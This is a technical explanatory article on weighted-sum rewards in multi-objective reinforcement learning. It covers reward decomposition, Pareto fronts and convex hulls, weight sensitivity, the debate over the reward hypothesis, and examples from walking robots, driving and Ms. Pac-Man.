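# Weighted-sum rewards in learned controllers: how separate objectives shape behaviour and make it easier to inspect

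## What a weighted-sum reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to act through trial and error. The designer writes a rule that produces a number, called the reward, after every step, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have used it to train walking robots, racing cars and players of board and video games. A controller is a trained system that chooses actions; most papers call it an agent.

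Designers usually want a controller to meet several objectives, which can conflict. A walking robot, for example, should move forward, stay upright and save its battery, but walking fast uses more energy and risks a fall. Because the training algorithm maximises a single number, designers commonly score each objective separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and add the results. The total is called a weighted-sum reward, and the operation is called linear scalarisation.

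### A walking robot as a learning problem

In Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross uneven ground from left to right. The task is part of Gymnasium, a public collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. According to the official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, the controller receives 24 numbers at each step: the tilt and speeds of the robot's body, the positions and speeds of its joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten range readings of the terrain. These numbers are the *state*. They include no coordinates, so the controller cannot directly read how far along the course the robot is. The *action* is four numbers between −1 and 1, one for the motor at each hip and knee. The simulator then advances one time step and returns a new state and a reward.

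The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. In general it is probabilistic, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. This randomness lets the controller try different actions during training.

One step's reward is poor evidence of whether an action was wise, because a lunge can gain ground now and put the robot on its face a second later. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

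$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent.

The *Q-function*, written Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. In the robot example, it is the expected number of points if the robot swings its left leg forward now and then walks as it usually does. This value depends on the policy, so a long stride may be worth a lot to a robot that recovers its balance well and very little to one that doesn't.

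Many algorithms for robots train an *actor* and a *critic* together. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network that takes in the 24 numbers and puts out the motor commands. The critic estimates the Q-function. The algorithm takes a recorded step, adds its reward to the discounted estimate for what comes next, and moves the critic's old estimate towards this sum. It also adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. After training, the robot can walk without the critic, but anyone who wants to know the future reward predicted for an action has to look in the critic.

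### From one reward to several

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the version of this problem with several objectives. The only change is that each step returns a list of at least two numbers, one for each objective. This list is the *reward vector*, and each entry is a *reward term*. A policy therefore has a *value vector*, which holds its expected discounted total reward for each objective.

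Single values put any two policies in order. Value vectors often don't, because one gait may earn more on progress and another more on energy. (The policies that no change can improve on one objective without a loss on another form the Pareto front.) A fixed weight for each of the m terms settles the matter by turning the vector back into one number:

$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + w_2R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_mR_m(s,a)$$

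Conventions for the weights differ. Hayes and colleagues require them to be positive and to sum to 1. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, allow any real numbers and set every weight to 1 unless they specify otherwise. Much of this difference is only notation. Doubling all the weights doubles every policy's total without changing how the policies rank, so positive weights can be rescaled to sum to 1. A minus sign or a factor of 100 can go in either the weight or the term.

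Published reward functions for walking robots differ in whether their weights sum to 1. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) uses weights of 1 for distance, −0.001 for jerk and −10 for a fall in a simple two-legged machine. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) adds up eight terms whose weights sum to 1: 0.45 for stepping, 0.15 for each of two others and 0.05 for each of the remaining five. The paper uses the same weights for two different robots and acknowledges that they were not tuned aggressively.

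Adding the terms up loses information. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase, and an owner who wants to know why it didn't swerve. With a single value, the owner learns only that swerving scored, say, 3.451 lower. If the values are kept separate, the owner might learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then object that the estimated risk to the dog seems wrong or that its weight seems too high.

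### The terms in two standard tasks

In Lunar Lander, another Gymnasium task, the controller lands a spacecraft on a pad using one main engine and side engines for steering. The standard software returns only the sum of the reward terms. MacGlashan and colleagues modified it to expose nine separate terms, and the source code of an older version, *lunar_lander.py*, gives the size of each.

| Term | What it measures | Points |
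|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the pad | −100 × change in distance |
| Velocity | Speed | −100 × change in speed |
| Angle | Tilt away from upright | −100 × change in tilt |
| Left leg, right leg (two terms) | Ground contact, 1 or 0 | +10 × change in contact, for each leg |
| Main engine | Power used | −0.30 per step at full power |
| Side engines | Power used | −0.03 per step at full power |
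| Landing | The craft has come to rest | +100, last step only |
| Crash | The craft has crashed or left the view | −100, last step only |

The position, velocity, angle and leg terms are *shaping* terms, intermediate rewards that make the task easier to learn. They depend on changes since the previous step. A lander that moves from 0.50 to 0.48 units from the pad, in the task's distance units, gains 2 points, and loses 0.3 if the main engine ran at full power during that step. Hovering gains nothing, even near the pad. A leg that touches down adds 10 points once, and the lander loses them if the leg lifts off again. A comment in the code puts the total fuel penalty for a hand-written landing routine at about 30 points, which is small compared with the 200 points that count as solving the task.

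On the last step, the +100 or −100 replaces the step's reward instead of adding to it, according to Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*. The reward is still a sum of terms, because every other term can count as zero on that step.

The task does not require nine terms. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version that returns the reward as a vector, has four: crash or landing, all the shaping combined, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. Only the nine-term split can show whether tilt or speed caused a low value, so how much anyone can learn from the reward later depends partly on how the designer divided it.

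MacGlashan and colleagues list four reward terms for Bipedal Walker: forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for using the motors, and a shaping term for keeping the head steady. Walking to the far end earns a little over 300 points, and a fall loses 100. The official documentation describes the motor penalty only as small and omits the head term. *gmgn 0.4.1*, a third-party reimplementation, includes the head term. In that version, the robot loses 5 points for each radian of added tilt and regains them when it straightens up, so a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) subtracts half a point. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on a variant with evenly spaced stumps and describes the same four kinds of term.

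### Why the total splits the same way

The weighted sum defines the reward for one step, but a controller's choices depend on long-run totals. These totals also split up exactly, and the proof in MacGlashan and colleagues reduces to three lines. E_π stands for the average over everything that can happen when the controller starts in state s with action a and then follows policy π.

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

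$$= E_\pi\Big[\sum_i w_i \sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$= \sum_i w_i\, E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The first line substitutes the weighted sum into the definition of the Q-function. The second regroups the terms by objective instead of by time step. The third uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds even when the terms depend on one another, as speed and energy use do. Each Q_i is the expected future total of one reward term, and a learned estimate of it is called a *component value*. The proof requires constant weights and the same discount factor for all the terms.

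Suppose a walking policy has expected totals of 12 for progress, −3 for energy and −2 for falls, and the weights are 1, 2 and 1. Its total value is

1 × 12 + 2 × (−3) + 1 × (−2) = 4.

Now the designer decides that energy matters more and raises its weight from 2 to 4. The same policy is worth

1 × 12 + 4 × (−3) + 1 × (−2) = −2.

This took no new training and no new measurements. The robot walks exactly as before, and only the score has changed.

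The identity in that example holds for one fixed policy, and everything later depends on this condition. All the averages in the proof run over the states and actions that π produces. If the designer retrains the robot under the new weights, the policy changes, and the totals of 12, −3 and −2 change with it. Say a slower gait was also possible, with totals of 7, −1 and −2. Its weighted sum is 3 under the old weights, below the fast gait's 4, but 1 under the new weights, above the fast gait's −2. Retraining would then favour the slow gait, which makes much less progress and uses a third of the energy. The designer could not have predicted this from the fast gait's totals alone. Between these two gaits, the switch comes at an energy weight of 2.5. Rescoring the old policy gives only a lower bound on the best result under the new weights. Because the old gait is still possible, the best policy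 must be worth at least −2.

MacGlashan and colleagues note that one limitation of their method is that component values describe what to expect under the policy already learned, so changing the weights does not show what a re-optimised policy would do. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that an engineer who wants to double a power plant's average output can't do so just by doubling the weight on power, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear.

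The components must also be evaluated under the same policy. If you add the most progress any gait could make to the lowest energy use any gait could manage, you may well get a total that no single gait can reach.

Linear scalarisation is linear only in how it adds up the weighted terms. Each term can be any nonlinear function of the state. In Lunar Lander, distance is the square root of a sum of squares, and the crash term is either on or off. The humanoid's reward in *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* includes a term for smooth motor use, exp(−0.25 × S/12), where S is the summed change in joint torques since the previous step. This term equals 1 when the torques don't change and falls to about 0.37 when S reaches 48. Its weight is 0.05, so smoothness can add at most 0.05 to the reward for a single step.

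A weighted sum is less flexible about long-run totals. A designer may not mind energy use until a trip exceeds some budget, and then mind it a great deal, but no fixed weight on total energy can express that preference. Hayes and colleagues point out that applying a non-linear preference to the totals breaks the additivity that many reinforcement learning methods rely on. In some cases the designer can get around this by adding the energy used so far to the state and including a penalty that applies once that amount passes the budget.

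### Splits by time and by agent

The same rule about averages also lets us split the Q-function by when the reward arrives. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train a controller to predict its next N rewards one by one, plus a remainder for everything after them. In their example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each, or up a path with a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down has a Q-value of 3.52 and going up 3.26. Split by time, going down is [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] and going up is [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26], so going down has the higher value only because the coins come sooner. Split by objective, going down is 3.52 from coins and 0 from treasure, while going up is 0 from coins and 3.26 from treasure. The split by objective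 shows where the reward comes from but not when it arrives. Towers and colleagues suggest that future work could combine the two splits.

Splitting a reward among several agents is a separate problem. When a team of robots earns one shared reward, there is often no record of how much each robot contributed, so an algorithm has to estimate the shares. The identity above can't be used for this, because it starts from terms that the designer has already written down for one controller with one policy. Research on teams also uses the phrase "value decomposition", which MacGlashan and colleagues apply to the split by objective, so readers have to check which of the two a paper is about.

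## Which policies a weighted sum can select

In the example of the two gaits, raising the energy weight past 2.5 made the slow gait score higher than the fast one. A real robot can walk in a vast number of ways, and a weighted sum can select only some of them. A gait can be impossible to select with any weights even when no other gait does at least as well on every objective.

### Policies as points on a plot

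Suppose a robot has two objectives, speed and energy saving, and only four policies are possible: a sprint (A), a brisk walk (B), a stroll (C) and a near standstill (D). Each policy has a value vector with two entries, so we can plot it as a point, with speed along the horizontal axis and energy saving up the vertical one. If the weight on speed is w and the weight on energy saving is 1 − w, a policy's total is

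$$w \times \text{speed} + (1-w) \times \text{energy saving}$$

| Policy | Value vector | Total | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sprint | (10, 0) | 10w | 2.0 | 5.0 | **8.0** |
| B, brisk walk | (7, 6) | 6 + w | 6.2 | **6.5** | 6.8 |
| C, stroll | (4, 7) | 7 − 3w | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| D, near standstill | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | **8.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The weights set a direction on the plot, which is close to the speed axis when w is large and close to the energy-saving axis when w is small. All points with the same total lie on a straight line at right angles to this direction. If we slide the line in that direction, the last policy it touches has the highest total, and perfect training would find that policy.

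A has the highest total when w is above 2/3, D when w is below 4/11 (about 0.36), and B in between. No weight selects C, because C beats B only when w is below 1/4 and beats D only when w is above 3/7. Yet no other policy is at least as good as C on both objectives, since A and B save less energy and D is slower.

No weight selects C because it lies below the straight line from B to D. At speed 4, that line passes through an energy saving of 7.71, while C saves only 7. If C saved 7.8, it would have the highest total, but only for w between about 0.355 and 0.375. A designer who tried weights in steps of 0.05 would go from 0.35 to 0.40 and miss it. Smaller steps could find C in that case, but no step size can when C saves 7. A designer who wants a stroll and keeps getting either a brisk walk or a near standstill may blame the training algorithm when the cause is the form of the reward.

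*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the same situation in mining. An equipment owner can send the equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if that site holds less in total, there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most.

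### Pareto front, convex hull and convex coverage set

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and it includes all four policies in the example. A jog at (6, 5) would not be on the front, because B is better on both objectives.

The *convex hull*, as Roijers and colleagues define it, contains every policy that has the highest total for at least one choice of weights. The term has a slightly different meaning in geometry. Here the convex hull is A, B and D. If all the weights are positive, every policy on the convex hull is also on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total. The reverse is not always true, since C is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull.

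A *convex coverage set* is a subset of the convex hull that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. Suppose the robot also had a policy at (3.5, 8), halfway between B and D. At w = 4/11 it would tie with both, and at every other weight B or D would score higher. It would belong to the convex hull, but a convex coverage set could leave it out.

If a weight is zero, training can settle on a dominated policy. At w = 1, a policy at (10, −5) ties with A because energy saving has zero weight. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, call such a policy weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every objective. A designer who sets a term's weight to zero therefore can't assume that training will pick the better of two policies that differ only on that term.

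A convex coverage set is useful when the weights will change. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to limit both delays and pollution, where the operator pays for pollution in credits whose price fluctuates. Replanning the whole system every day may take too much computing, so the operator can compute a coverage set once and pick the best policy from it when the day's price is known. A single controller that takes the weights as an input can also handle changing weights.

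### Why behaviour changes in jumps

The highest achievable total is itself a function of the weights:

$$V^*(w) = \max_\pi \big[\, w\,V^\pi_{\text{speed}} + (1-w)\,V^\pi_{\text{energy}} \,\big]$$

In the example, this function falls along D's line from 10 to 6.36 as w goes from 0 to 4/11. It then rises along B's line to 6.67 at w = 2/3, and along A's line to 10 at w = 1. Each piece is straight because each policy's total is linear in w. The slope of a piece is the policy's speed minus its energy saving: −10 for D, 1 for B and 10 for A. The slopes increase as w increases, so the function is convex, or bowl-shaped.

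For any set of policies, the best available total is a convex function of the weights. At the weights halfway between two settings, the best policy's total is the average of its totals at the two settings, and neither of those can exceed the best total available at that setting. The function at the midpoint is therefore never above the average of its values at the two ends, which is what convexity means. If a finite set of policies includes a best policy for every setting of the weights, the function is also made of flat pieces, however many objectives there are.

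Within one piece, the best policy stays the same. A designer who raises w from 0.40 to 0.65 sees no change in an optimally trained robot. When w rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the robot switches from a brisk walk to a sprint and its energy saving falls from 6 to 0. The best total rises only from 6.66 to 6.70, so a designer who watches only the total reward would hardly notice the switch. A robot with thousands of possible gaits could have many short pieces instead of three long ones, and its behaviour might then seem to change gradually.

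### What raising one weight guarantees

In the example, more weight on speed never makes the robot slower. As w rises, the speed total goes from 0 to 7 to 10. The same holds for any number of objectives, as long as training finds the exact optimum and the other weights keep the same ratios to one another. Only the ratios between weights affect which policies are optimal, so we can hold the other weights fixed and raise the weight on speed from v to v′.

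Let the best policy under the old weights have a speed total of x and a weighted total of S from all the other objectives. Let the best policy under the new weights have x′ and S′. Each policy is the best under its own weights, so exchanging one for the other can't improve the total:

$$vx + S \ge vx' + S'$$

$$v'x' + S' \ge v'x + S$$

Adding the two lines cancels S and S′ and leaves

$$(v' - v)(x' - x) \ge 0$$

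Since v′ is larger than v, x′ can't be smaller than x. The first line then shows that S′ can't be larger than S, so any gain in speed comes with a combined loss in the other objectives. One of them may still improve if the rest worsen enough.

The guarantee fails if the ratios among the other weights change. Suppose stability is added as a third objective, and the robot can follow either of two policies, with totals of (6, 0, 4) and (5, 5, 0) for speed, energy saving and stability. Under weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the weighted sums are 4.4 and 2.5, so the first policy is better. Under weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they are 3.4 and 4.5, so the second is better. The speed total has fallen from 6 to 5 even though the weight on speed has increased, because much of the weight on stability has moved to energy saving. This can easily happen by accident when a designer changes several weights at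 once and then rescales them to sum to 1.

For an arbitrary change of weights, the same addition gives a weaker result. If the change in each weight is multiplied by the change in that objective's total, the sum of these products can't be negative. In the stability example, the sum is −0.1 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 3. The speed total can fall because the other two products outweigh the −0.1 from speed.

Imperfect training also breaks the guarantee. If the old policy falls short of the best possible total by e and the new one by e′, then by the inequalities the speed total could drop by as much as (e + e′)/(v′ − v). For example, if each policy is 0.1 short and the designer raises the weight from 1.0 to 1.1, the speed total could fall by 2. Small changes in weight are therefore the least reliable, because even a small training error can reverse their effect.

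Even at the exact optimum, the guarantee applies only to the average discounted total from the start. A robot with a higher weight on speed may still slow down at some points on the course, for example to avoid a stumble that would delay it more.

### Mixing policies, and what counts as a good average

Now let the robot choose at random at the start of each trip, with a 75 per cent chance of B and a 25 per cent chance of D. Its average value vector is

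0.75 × (7, 6) + 0.25 × (0, 10) = (5.25, 7).

This mixture matches C's energy saving and beats its speed, so on average it dominates C. If the share of B is between 4/7 and 3/4, the mixture beats C on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues warn against mixing policies that are not neighbours on the convex hull. For example, an equal mixture of A and D gives (5, 5), which is worse than B on both objectives.

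On any single trip, however, the robot with the mixed policy either walks briskly or hardly moves, and never strolls. Whether the mixture is better than C depends on what its owner cares about. Suppose the robot needs an energy saving of at least 7 to have enough charge for an emergency, so the owner's utility u equals speed if the saving is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. We can apply this rule in two ways, assuming for simplicity that each policy earns the same totals on every trip.

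| | Utility of the average return | Average utility per episode |
|---|---|---|
| C on every trip | 4 | 4 |
| B on 75% of trips, D on 25% | 5.25 | 0 |

The *utility of the average return* averages the value vectors first and then applies the rule. This makes sense if savings on one trip can make up for waste on another, as with a yearly electricity bill. The *average utility per episode* applies the rule to each trip, then averages the results. The mixture is worthless here because B saves too little energy and D has no speed. Hayes and colleagues draw the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost, time and comfort over many journeys or on each one, and they note that the two aims require different methods.

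With a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So a weighted sum cannot express the owner's wish to get the balance right on every trip. It also gives no reason to mix B and D, because a mixture's total lies between their totals.

A random choice may be unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where tossing a coin to decide a patient's care may be inappropriate.

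A controller can sometimes balance objectives well without randomness by alternating between actions. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a single state has three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action earns (10, 10). Alternating between the other two earns about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives within a single run. But the controller has to remember which action it took last, and a policy that depends only on the current state can't do that.

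Preferences about single episodes can also make the best action depend on what has already happened. Suppose utility is the smaller of two totals, and the controller must choose between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has (3, 3) so far, (4, 4) is better, because the smaller total becomes 7 instead of 3. If it has (5, 0), (0, 5) is better, because the smaller total becomes 5 instead of 4. A controller that sees only its current position, and not its totals so far, can't choose correctly in both cases.

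### The shape of the set of all values

If the robot may mix its four policies freely, the possible average value vectors fill a triangle with corners at A, B and D. C lies inside it. The Pareto front of this larger set consists of the edges from A to B and from B to D, and it no longer has any dents.

In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove a general version of this. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. When it has finitely many states and actions and policies may randomise, the value vectors of all policies form a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a triangle or a cube. Each corner is the value vector of at least one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

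The proof goes through a record of how each policy spends its time. Write μ(s, a) for the share of discounted time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. It is an established result that the set of all possible records is a convex polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. The policy's total for objective i is then

$$V_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

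This formula is linear in the shares, and a linear formula maps a polytope to a polytope. The value vectors therefore form a polytope, and each of its corners comes from a corner of the polytope of shares.

Qiu and colleagues prove the same for tasks with fixed-length episodes. They show that if policies may randomise, every policy on the Pareto front has the highest total for some set of positive weights. When only deterministic policies are allowed, the front can include policies, such as C, that no set of weights selects.

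A designer still cannot obtain every mixture by setting the weights. At w = 4/11, B, D and every mixture of the two have the same total. No choice of w reliably produces the 75:25 mixture, because training at 4/11 may return any of these policies, and a slightly different w gives pure B or pure D. Qiu and colleagues count this as a lack of control over the result. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, add that methods based on weighted sums tend to concentrate on the corners in practice. They prove that a certain smooth non-linear combination has exactly one best value vector for each choice of positive weights, and that this vector moves continuously as the weights change, provided no weight gets too close to zero.

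Li and colleagues also show that if an edge connects two corners, the deterministic policies at those corners almost always take different actions in exactly one state. This is because the value vectors of policies that randomise between the two trace a straight line if the two differ in only one state. If they differ in several states, the value vectors usually trace a curve, which can't be an edge of a polytope.

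This makes an exact search much shorter. With eight states and seven actions there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours that differ from it in one state. The algorithm of Li and colleagues finds one optimal policy for an arbitrary set of positive weights, then moves from corner to corner along the Pareto front. In tests with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, it recovered the whole front every time. The comparison method started from all the non-dominated deterministic policies, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of actions.

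With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners by straight lines gives the whole Pareto front, but with three or more, the corners alone are not enough to determine it. Li and colleagues give an example with only four states and three actions in which one corner belongs to the front, none of the flat faces that meet there do, and only an edge connects that corner to the rest of the front.

The result on neighbours implies that when a weight crosses a threshold, the exactly optimal policy typically changes its action in just one state. The outcome can still change a great deal, because a different turn at one junction can put the robot on another route for the rest of the trip.

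It is doubtful how far this result applies to trained robots. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the task can start in any state. Bipedal Walker's sensor readings and motor commands are continuous, and changing a neural network's output in one state usually changes it in similar states too. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions make up a vanishing fraction of all possible rewards and transition probabilities. Hand-designed tasks often have many equal rewards and moves with only one possible outcome, so a given benchmark may be one of the exceptions.

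### The dispute over whether one reward is enough

C is a small example of a larger disagreement about whether a single number can represent what designers want. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

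Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote two premises from that paper. The first is that a single reward can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. The second is that methods for special cases, such as multiple objectives, usually don't generalise, while solving the general problem also solves the special cases.

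Vamplew and colleagues reject both arguments. They reply that weighted sums miss any policy in a dent of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priority among objectives. They also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general than methods for single rewards, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. They add that a learner with separate rewards can prepare for goals it doesn't have yet, and that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, which act on different time scales. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation and basic communication.

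The argument about dents is correct, but it applies only to weighted sums of the terms already on the list, and only if the designer won't accept mixtures. A different single reward could select C, such as one that gives a point whenever the robot does what C would do. But to write that reward the designer must already know C, which leaves nothing for training to discover. The point about future goals is stronger, because a learner that sees only the sum often can't recover the parts. However, it concerns what the learner can find out, not which goals a reward can express. The evidence from animals seems the weakest, since a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is.

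Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took a different approach and worked out exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and state five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
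- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: a preference for X over Y doesn't change if each is combined with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

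They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step, reproduces them. The discount factor may vary from step to step. If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward can still reproduce them, but it may depend on the entire history.

The robot owner's rule about energy violates independence if the owner applies it to averages. A and B are both worth 0 under the rule, so the owner is indifferent between them. If each is combined with a 25 per cent chance of D, the mixture with B is worth 5.25, but the mixture with A, whose averages are (7.5, 2.5), is still worth 0.

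If the owner applies the rule to each trip, it meets the first four conditions but violates temporal γ-indifference. For example, a future with a speed of 5 and an energy saving of 6 is worth 0, and so is a future with 0 for both. If a step that saves 1 unit of energy is added before each, they are worth 5 and 0. No factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 5. Adding the running total to the state avoids this problem, as it does with an energy budget, but it doesn't help with the rule for averages.

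A strict priority violates continuity. If safety always comes before speed, no gamble between a fast safe trip and a crash is exactly as good as a slow safe trip, because any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than the slow trip. The theorem therefore supports Vamplew and colleagues on this point. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a sensible designer would accept a small enough risk of a crash, and then the dispute is about what people should want.

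Completeness requires that any two options be comparable. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement, but someone who has no view on how to compare justice with mercy does not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that don't involve such incomparable values.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) starts from tasks instead of preferences over histories. It proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms that check whether a reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does. For example, suppose a robot uses two corridors, and the designer wants it to keep left in both or right in both, with these two policies equally good and all others worse. If both policies are optimal under some Markov reward, then left and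 right must each be a best action in each corridor. But any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so keeping left in one corridor and right in the other would also be optimal, even though the designer considers it worse.

Bowling and colleagues are wary of defining goals by behaviour in this way because it can reduce intelligence to carrying out a policy that the goal already specifies, as when the robot is rewarded for imitating C. They prefer to define goals by outcomes, before anything is known about the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

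Even where a suitable single reward exists, writing it down may be the wrong way to make a decision. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Planners could in principle put a price on the view, for example by estimating how much nearby house prices would fall. But a committee whose members disagree may find it much easier to choose between a few finished plans than to agree on weights for hypothetical trade-offs.

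## Why a weight is not a priority, and how terms shape behaviour in training

In the example with four policies, both objectives ran from 0 to 10, so a weight of 0.8 on speed made speed the more important objective. The terms of a real reward function rarely have matching scales, so a term with a small weight can determine most of what a controller does, while a term with a large weight has no effect.

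### What a term's effect depends on

A policy π has a higher weighted sum than a policy π′ when

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(V_i^{\pi} - V_i^{\pi'}\big) > 0$$

A term's influence on the choice is therefore its weight multiplied by the gap between the two policies' totals for that term. That gap depends on the term's units, how often the controller receives it, the discount factor, and how much the controller's actions can change the term.

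Published rewards for self-driving cars give examples of each. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers and gives the full reward functions of ten, which date from 2017 to 2020.

Units matter in the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 2 points when the car moves entirely into the opposite lane. A one-kilometre trip earns 1,000 points, so the lane penalty hardly counts. If the designers had measured progress in kilometres and kept the weight at 1, the same trip would earn 1 point, and a car that finished it in the wrong lane would score less than one that stayed parked.

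The driving system CIRL shows how a penalty's effect depends on how often it applies. Its reward subtracts 100 points each for hitting another vehicle and for overlapping the opposite lane. A crash ends the episode, so its penalty applies only once. The lane penalty applies at every 0.1-second step, so overlapping the opposite lane for one second subtracts 1,000 points, ten times the crash penalty.

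Discounting depends on the length of a step as well as the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a crash worth −100 that lies ten seconds ahead counts as −95 now if each step lasts two seconds, but only as −37 if each step lasts 0.1 seconds. CIRL combines steps of 0.1 seconds with a factor of 0.9, so the same crash counts as about −0.003. Training with these settings gives a controller almost no incentive to act on a danger ten seconds ahead, whatever the weight on crashes.

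Another reward function in the review gives 1 point at every step, subtracts a penalty for driving faster or slower than the desired speed, and subtracts 0.01 for a lane change. The constant point can't change which policy is best, although it looks like the largest term. The task never ends and collisions appear to be impossible, so every policy receives the point at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 100 to every policy's total. If the task ended at the first crash, the same point per step would be a strong incentive to avoid crashing.

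Two terms can also measure the same thing, in which case their weights add up. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for collisions alongside a penalty for repair costs. Both count damage to the car itself, so the reward penalises that damage more than either weight suggests.

### The Pac-Man controllers

Septon, Huber and colleagues trained three controllers to play Ms. Pac-Man for a user study (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). The player moves through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. A few larger power pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, during which the player can eat the ghosts too. All three controllers had the same four reward terms but different weights.

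| | Normal pill | Power pill | Blue ghost | Dying | Resulting order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before weighting | 1 | 5 | 20, 40, 80, 160 | −10 | |
| Weights, normal-pill controller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Weights, power-pill controller | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Weights, ghost controller | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

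With equal weights, the controller concentrated on normal pills, even though they have the smallest reward. Septon and colleagues explain that the maze has far more of them than power pills or ghosts. To make a controller prioritise power pills, they set the weights so that one power pill was worth 500 normal pills. To make one prioritise ghosts, they made the first ghost worth 2,000 normal pills, compared with 20 under equal weights.

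Ease of learning probably mattered as well as the number of pills. Eating four ghosts in a row earns 300 points, as much as a lot of pills, but the controller first has to reach a power pill and then catch each ghost before it stops being edible. Normal pills lie all along its path, so a controller that is still learning collects them from its first moves, while it catches ghosts only by luck.

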